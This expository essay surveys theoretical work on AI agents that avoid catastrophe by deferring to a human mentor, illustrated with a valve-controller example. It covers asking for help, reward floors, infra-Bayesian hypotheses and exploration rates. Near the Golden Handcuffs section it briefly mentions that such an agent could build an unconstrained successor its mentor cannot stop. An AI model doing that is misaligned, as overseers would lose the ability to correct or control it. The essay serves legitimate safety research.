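In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose only goal is to avoid irreparable harm. On each step the agent sees the current state and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs over all steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

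Most learning theory adds up payoffs, which hides disasters. Suppose the payoff at each step is the agent's chance of surviving that step. If the payoff is 1 on 9,999 steps and 0 on one, the average is 0.9999, but the chance of surviving every step is the product, which is zero. An agent with a payoff of 0.9999 on all 10,000 steps has the same average and a 37% chance of surviving them all.

Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against its mentor:

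$$\text{regret}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\bigl(x_t,m(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(x_t,a_t)$$

Here p_t(x, a) is the payoff of action a in state x on step t, a_t is the agent's action, and m(x_t) is the action the mentor would take in the same state. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer. The total risk can shrink in longer runs because the agent knows the run's length T in advance and can be stricter when T is large. The agent never sees a payoff. In reality, nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred.

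Plaut and colleagues begin by proving that this goal is impossible in general. For any agent that asks questions in a share of time steps that goes to zero, there are worlds in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does.

Suppose the state is a number between zero and one, drawn at random on each of a million steps, and there are two actions. An adversary divides the range into 10,000 sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which action is safe there. The other action's chance of causing a catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of the section to one in 20,000 in the middle. The mentor knows every coin toss, but each answer reveals only one of them. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and the chance that it gets through all million steps without a catastrophe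 is about one in 77,000.

The proof needs more sections than the agent has questions, but far fewer than it has steps. With a million sections, an agent that was wrong on every step would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving, because the danger changes gradually and can't build up much within such a narrow section.

### Learning from similar states

The positive result rests on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor took some action in one state, then that action should be nearly as safe in a similar state as whatever the mentor would do there. For some constant κ and all states x and x′,

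$$\bigl|\,p_t(x,m(x))-p_t(x,m(x'))\,\bigr|\;\le\;\kappa\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where the right-hand side is κ times the distance between the states.

This isn't enough on its own, because the worlds with 10,000 coin tosses satisfy it and the agent still fails in them. The mentor's policy there is too complicated to learn from a few questions. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that the agent could learn any policy in this class by standard methods if errors did no lasting harm. An example is the class of rules for replacing a seal once its wear passes some level, as long as the wear readings don't cluster too tightly.

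Their agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor on randomly chosen steps and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. On other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends. It then finds the most similar past state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor. The random questions limit how many errors the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each error can be.

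Something like local generalization is necessary. If every action except the mentor's were certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to match the mentor's action every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this while asking few questions, even when the mentor's policy is simple.

### The switch and the state

Whether this protects the plant depends on what the state includes. Suppose it includes the cycle count, and the operator, who knows the seal's rated life, replaces the seal before cycle 12,001. If the controller instead copies what the operator did one cycle earlier, the payoff on cycle 12,001 falls from 1 to 0. Local generalization then holds only if κ is at least 1 per cycle. With κ that large, an answer about one cycle is no evidence about the next.

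Because κ is so large, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a run of realistic length. Suppose the plant is due to run for 20,000 cycles and the designer rescales the cycle count to a range of zero to one. With the settings in the proof, the controller asks on a random fifth of cycles, and also whenever it has gone more than 27 cycles without asking about an unfamiliar state. The operator would have about a 22% chance of being in charge on cycle 12,001.

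A better description of the state would help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses spots on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at a size of 3 millimetres. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres look alike if size is the only measure, but a description that reflects the jump would place them far apart. For the valve, the designer could add a feature that changes when the seal passes its rated life, so the controller would treat cycle 12,001 as unfamiliar and ask for help. This works only if someone knows the rated life.

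Now suppose the state leaves out the count and looks the same on every cycle. The distance between cycles 12,000 and 12,001 is then zero. By definition, the mentor's action depends only on the state, so the operator runs the valve on both cycles. Local generalization holds because the two actions it compares are the same. On cycle 12,001 the valve fails and destroys the plant, just as it would if the controller ran it. Both products are zero, so the regret is zero and the guarantee still holds.

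An operator who keeps a private count could do better, but the theorem doesn't cover such a mentor because their actions would depend on something outside the state.

The guarantee here relies on a safe mentor and a measure of similarity that tracks danger, instead of on detection. Plaut and colleagues think a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

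### Actions that can't be undone

The 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor on the same states and covers only safety. In the 2025 extension, actions determine which states come next, and there may be no way back from some of them. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which.

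Some definitions of success avoid this difficulty by judging an agent only from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected reward approaches the best achievable from that position. An agent in a trap meets this definition because it can't do any better from there.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that meeting this standard is dangerous. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum. Under that assumption, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity to cause it. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, and in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its other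 abilities too.

Splicing explains why. For any sequence of actions the agent has stopped trying, some environment matches its whole record and gives the maximum reward forever once it tries that sequence again. To be optimal in that environment, the agent has to keep trying the sequence, and it can't tell that environment from the real one until it does. An agent that must succeed in every environment by its own efforts therefore has to test every sequence of actions, including any that would kill it.

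Plaut and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent rely on the mentor and requiring only that it do about as well as the mentor. They start both in the same state, let each act separately, and compare their total rewards. An agent that falls into a trap on its first step loses reward relative to the mentor on every later step. They prove that as the run gets longer, the agent's average loss per step goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help.

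The algorithm is essentially the earlier one. The proof treats the chance of moving into a good state as a payoff. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour satisfies the earlier bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalization, including the ones the proof constructs. When the total loss is a sum instead of a product, the loss in reward is at most T + 1 times the earlier bound on the total loss. That earlier bound shrinks to zero as T grows, so the loss in reward grows more slowly than T.

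The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a state. If that number is n, the bound on questions grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 534,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer need to ask about every region of the state space.

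They also assume that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The CoinRun agents show how hard such a detector is to build in practice, since even the better of the two unfamiliarity scores didn't respond to a coin in the middle of a level.

The extension requires that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. This fails if the state leaves out the valve's cycle count, because cycles 12,000 and 12,001 then look identical even though running the valve has different consequences on each.

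### A reward floor the agent never reaches

The Golden Handcuffs agent, which Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in April 2026, needs no measure of distance. Rewards in the true environment lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new, while its hypotheses still allow for a large loss.

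Before each action, the agent calculates the value of its best plan, averaged over all its hypotheses and scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If this value is −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action. Suppose the agent gives probability q to receiving −L on every step from now on. In every other case the value is at most 1, so

$$V\;\le\;(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot(-L)\;=\;1-(L+1)\,q$$

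This is −1 or below whenever q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor. This agent only takes an average, without the separate search for the worst case that Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needed.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, so that it can learn any better strategy the mentor knows. The chance of a handover on step t is t^(−1/3), which is 4.4% on cycle 12,001. With a discount of 0.9, meaning that each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the mentor keeps control for about 16 cycles. The operator would be running the valve about 40% of the time at that stage, and still about 3% of the time after a billion cycles. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with this schedule the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor on almost all steps in the long run.

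For the safety handovers alone, they prove a limit that doesn't grow with time:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of safety deferrals}]\;\le\;\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where γ is the discount and w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. If L is 1,000, γ is 0.9 and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 693,000. At one cycle a minute, that many handovers would take the operator 16 months. The actual number could be much smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out a figure of this size.

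This limit, like the one on the Solomonoff prior's total error, exists because hypotheses lose weight when they predict wrongly. Each time the agent receives a good reward, the hypotheses that predicted a negative one lose weight.

### Moments that are easy to describe

The agent is most cautious at moments that a short program can pick out. Ebtekar and Cohen measure how short that program can be using stopping complexity, a concept from earlier work by other mathematicians. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at the present moment. A program that halts when the pressure first passes ten bar is short, so that moment has low stopping complexity. A moment in the middle of a routine has high stopping complexity, because the program has to single it out from many similar moments.

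Another splice connects this to caution. Any environment that fits the record can be combined with any program that halts now to define a new environment, which behaves like the original until the program halts and gives reward −L forever afterwards. The new environment's description is longer than the original's by only the length of the halting program plus a constant. So if that program is short, an agent with a Solomonoff prior has to give the disaster a substantial probability, however good its record is.

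Let E be an event that a program can recognise from the history, such as "the controller has just started the valve's 8,192nd cycle", and let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. If

$$L\;\ge\;2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a constant C that depends on the programming language, the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. With L = 1,000, this covers only events for which K(E) + C is below about 10 bits. In most languages, that leaves room for very little. An event that took 100 bits would need an L of at least 10³⁰, and the limit on deferrals would rise in proportion.

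One precedent is not always enough, but a larger L can guarantee more. If L is a thousand times larger than the condition requires, the agent leaves at least the first 36 occurrences of E to its mentors. This could help with a rare event such as a power dip. If the dip appears in the observations before the valve has to respond, the operator would handle the first few, so the agent would not act alone in a situation it had never seen.

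A switch at a fixed cycle is harder to cover. The number 8,192 has a short description because it is 2¹³, so an agent with a suitable L would call the operator on that cycle. But most numbers between 1 and 16,384 have no description much shorter than 14 bits, and 12,001 is probably one of them. Even if C were zero, covering a 14-bit event would require an L of 16,384. The limit on safety deferrals would then be about 11 million, or nearly 22 years of cycles. Like the pessimistic agent at a very high β, this agent would be equally cautious on all 16,384 cycles.

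No choice of programming language avoids this trade-off. For a program made of random bits, the chances of halting at each moment of a given history add up to less than one. With L = 1,000, the theorem guarantees a handover only where that chance is at least 2 in 1,001, so it can cover at most 500 moments in the whole history, equal to about 3% of the valve's first 16,384 cycles. The agent might also hand over at other moments for different reasons, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

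An operator who knows nothing about the seal would still run cycle 8,192 after a handover, and the agent would then have its precedent.

The limit on deferrals still depends on realizability, because the agent might defer forever if w(μ) is zero. The proof of the safety result doesn't use w(μ). It relies on the class containing, for every environment, copies that turn disastrous at each easily described moment. The Solomonoff class has this property, but a working agent has to use a smaller class.

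If a designer extended the reward range of the controller with nine environments down to −1,000, the controller's predicted value would still be positive, because none of the nine environments ever predicts a negative reward. The controller would therefore never trigger a handover. The designer would have to add the disastrous copies deliberately and choose which moments they start from.

Another drawback is that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't achieve any easily described result that its mentors have never achieved. It could also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop that successor. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to show whether any setting of L is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

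### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The guarantees so far rely either on hypotheses that describe the whole environment or on a mentor who makes such hypotheses unnecessary. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning agents, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. Such a hypothesis limits what can happen but makes no predictions within those limits.

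*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but people's behaviour is hard to predict and may depend on what the robot did before. The robot's hypothesis can assign fixed probabilities to the objects' movements and a set of possible probabilities to the people's behaviour.

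A hypothesis gives each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The environment satisfies the hypothesis if the actual distribution always lies in the set, whatever has happened before. The distribution can change within the set between rounds, even in the worst way for the agent. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a loose constraint and a tight one may both hold.

The value of an action under a hypothesis M is its expected reward in the worst case that M allows. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent's total reward over T rounds with what the best action under M would guarantee:

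$$\text{regret}=T\cdot\max_a\,\min_{P\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward}]\;-\;\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

where M(a) is the set of distributions that M gives to action a. A low regret for every true hypothesis means that the agent earns, on average, almost as much as the most optimistic of them guarantees.

For the valve, suppose a leak loses one cycle's output but does no lasting damage. One hypothesis might be that a cycle with a fresh seal earns 0.5, after the cost of the seal, and that a cycle with an old seal earns either 0.8 or nothing, in any pattern. This hypothesis is true in the fixed-count world, even though it doesn't specify a change at cycle 12,001. The guaranteed reward is 0.5 per cycle, because the controller can always fit a fresh seal. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have a guarantee in this world only if its hypothesis class included the right switching time.

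These guarantees still require realizability, but in a form that is easier to satisfy. At least one hypothesis in the class has to be true for the whole run, and it has to be informative, because a hypothesis that allows anything is always true but guarantees nothing. The agent's clean record can't show that a tighter constraint will continue to hold.

The guarantee also does not make the controller stop before cycle 12,001. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that old seals always earn 0.8. If this is true, the controller must use old seals on nearly every cycle to have low regret. The fixed-count world looks exactly the same as this one for the first 12,000 cycles, so the controller will almost certainly run cycle 12,001 on the old seal there too.

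Appel and Kosoy's learning method resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast when that forecast falls outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm picks forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. If the forecasts kept falling outside a true hypothesis's set, its bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward, which keeps the forecasts from becoming too optimistic.

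For one of the two settings they study in detail, robust linear bandits, their regret bound grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The other setting consists of repeated episodes, each of which starts afresh. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the regret over T episodes grows as

$$\sqrt{H^2S^3A\,T}$$

again apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With ten states, two actions and ten steps, an average regret below 0.1 per episode would take about 20 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy also don't claim that their algorithms are fast enough to run.

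These bounds concern the total reward. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, a regret of √T is 1,000, which allows the agent to lose the full reward of 1 in each of 1,000 rounds. That may be acceptable for leaks that a technician can mop up.

If the leak destroys the plant, the guarantee becomes empty. No action earns anything afterwards, so "a fresh seal earns 0.5" is no longer true. Every hypothesis that is true in such a world allows every action to earn nothing, so the best reward these hypotheses guarantee is zero, which a controller achieves even if it destroys the plant.

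### Asking at a constant rate

An agent can ask questions at random without judging when its model is wrong. In the 2025 extension, the rate of random questions falls as the planned run gets longer. When one number describes each state, the rate is about 3% for a million steps and 0.1% for a trillion.

An agent can also lower its rate of exploration over time, but it may then miss rare features of the environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* makes this point about agents that explore with probability 1/t on step t. Suppose a feature appears only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, such an agent explores on just one of these infinitely many steps, and there is a 29% chance that it never explores on any of them. An agent with a constant 1% rate will eventually explore when the feature appears, but this takes 100 appearances on average,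 and the hundredth comes on step 2¹⁰⁰.

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of handing over control goes to zero. But what it expects to learn depends on its own hypotheses. If "the valve fails on cycle 12,001" has a millionth of the weight of "the valve never fails", the expected information from watching that cycle is about 0.00002 bits. If the agent doesn't have the first hypothesis at all, the expected information is zero.

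A constant rate doesn't depend on the agent's hypotheses. At 1%, the valve controller would call the operator about 120 times in 12,000 cycles, which would take two hours instead of the 200 hours needed to call every cycle. As in CoinRun, this works well when the mentor has many chances to help. If the seal visibly weeps for 300 cycles before it fails, and the controller has no sensor for this, the operator would have a 95% chance of being there for at least one of those cycles.

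The answers also show how often the agent and the mentor disagree. If the mentor would have done the same as the agent on all of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, then by the rule of three, the rate of disagreement over the period sampled is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This bound holds however wrong the agent's model is. But a controller that disagrees with a well-informed operator only on cycle 12,001 is also well within the bound.

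If the agent calls the operator on 1% of steps, it meets 99% of traps alone when they last a single step and give no warning. For the operator to be present at 99% of these traps, the agent would have to call on 99% of all steps.
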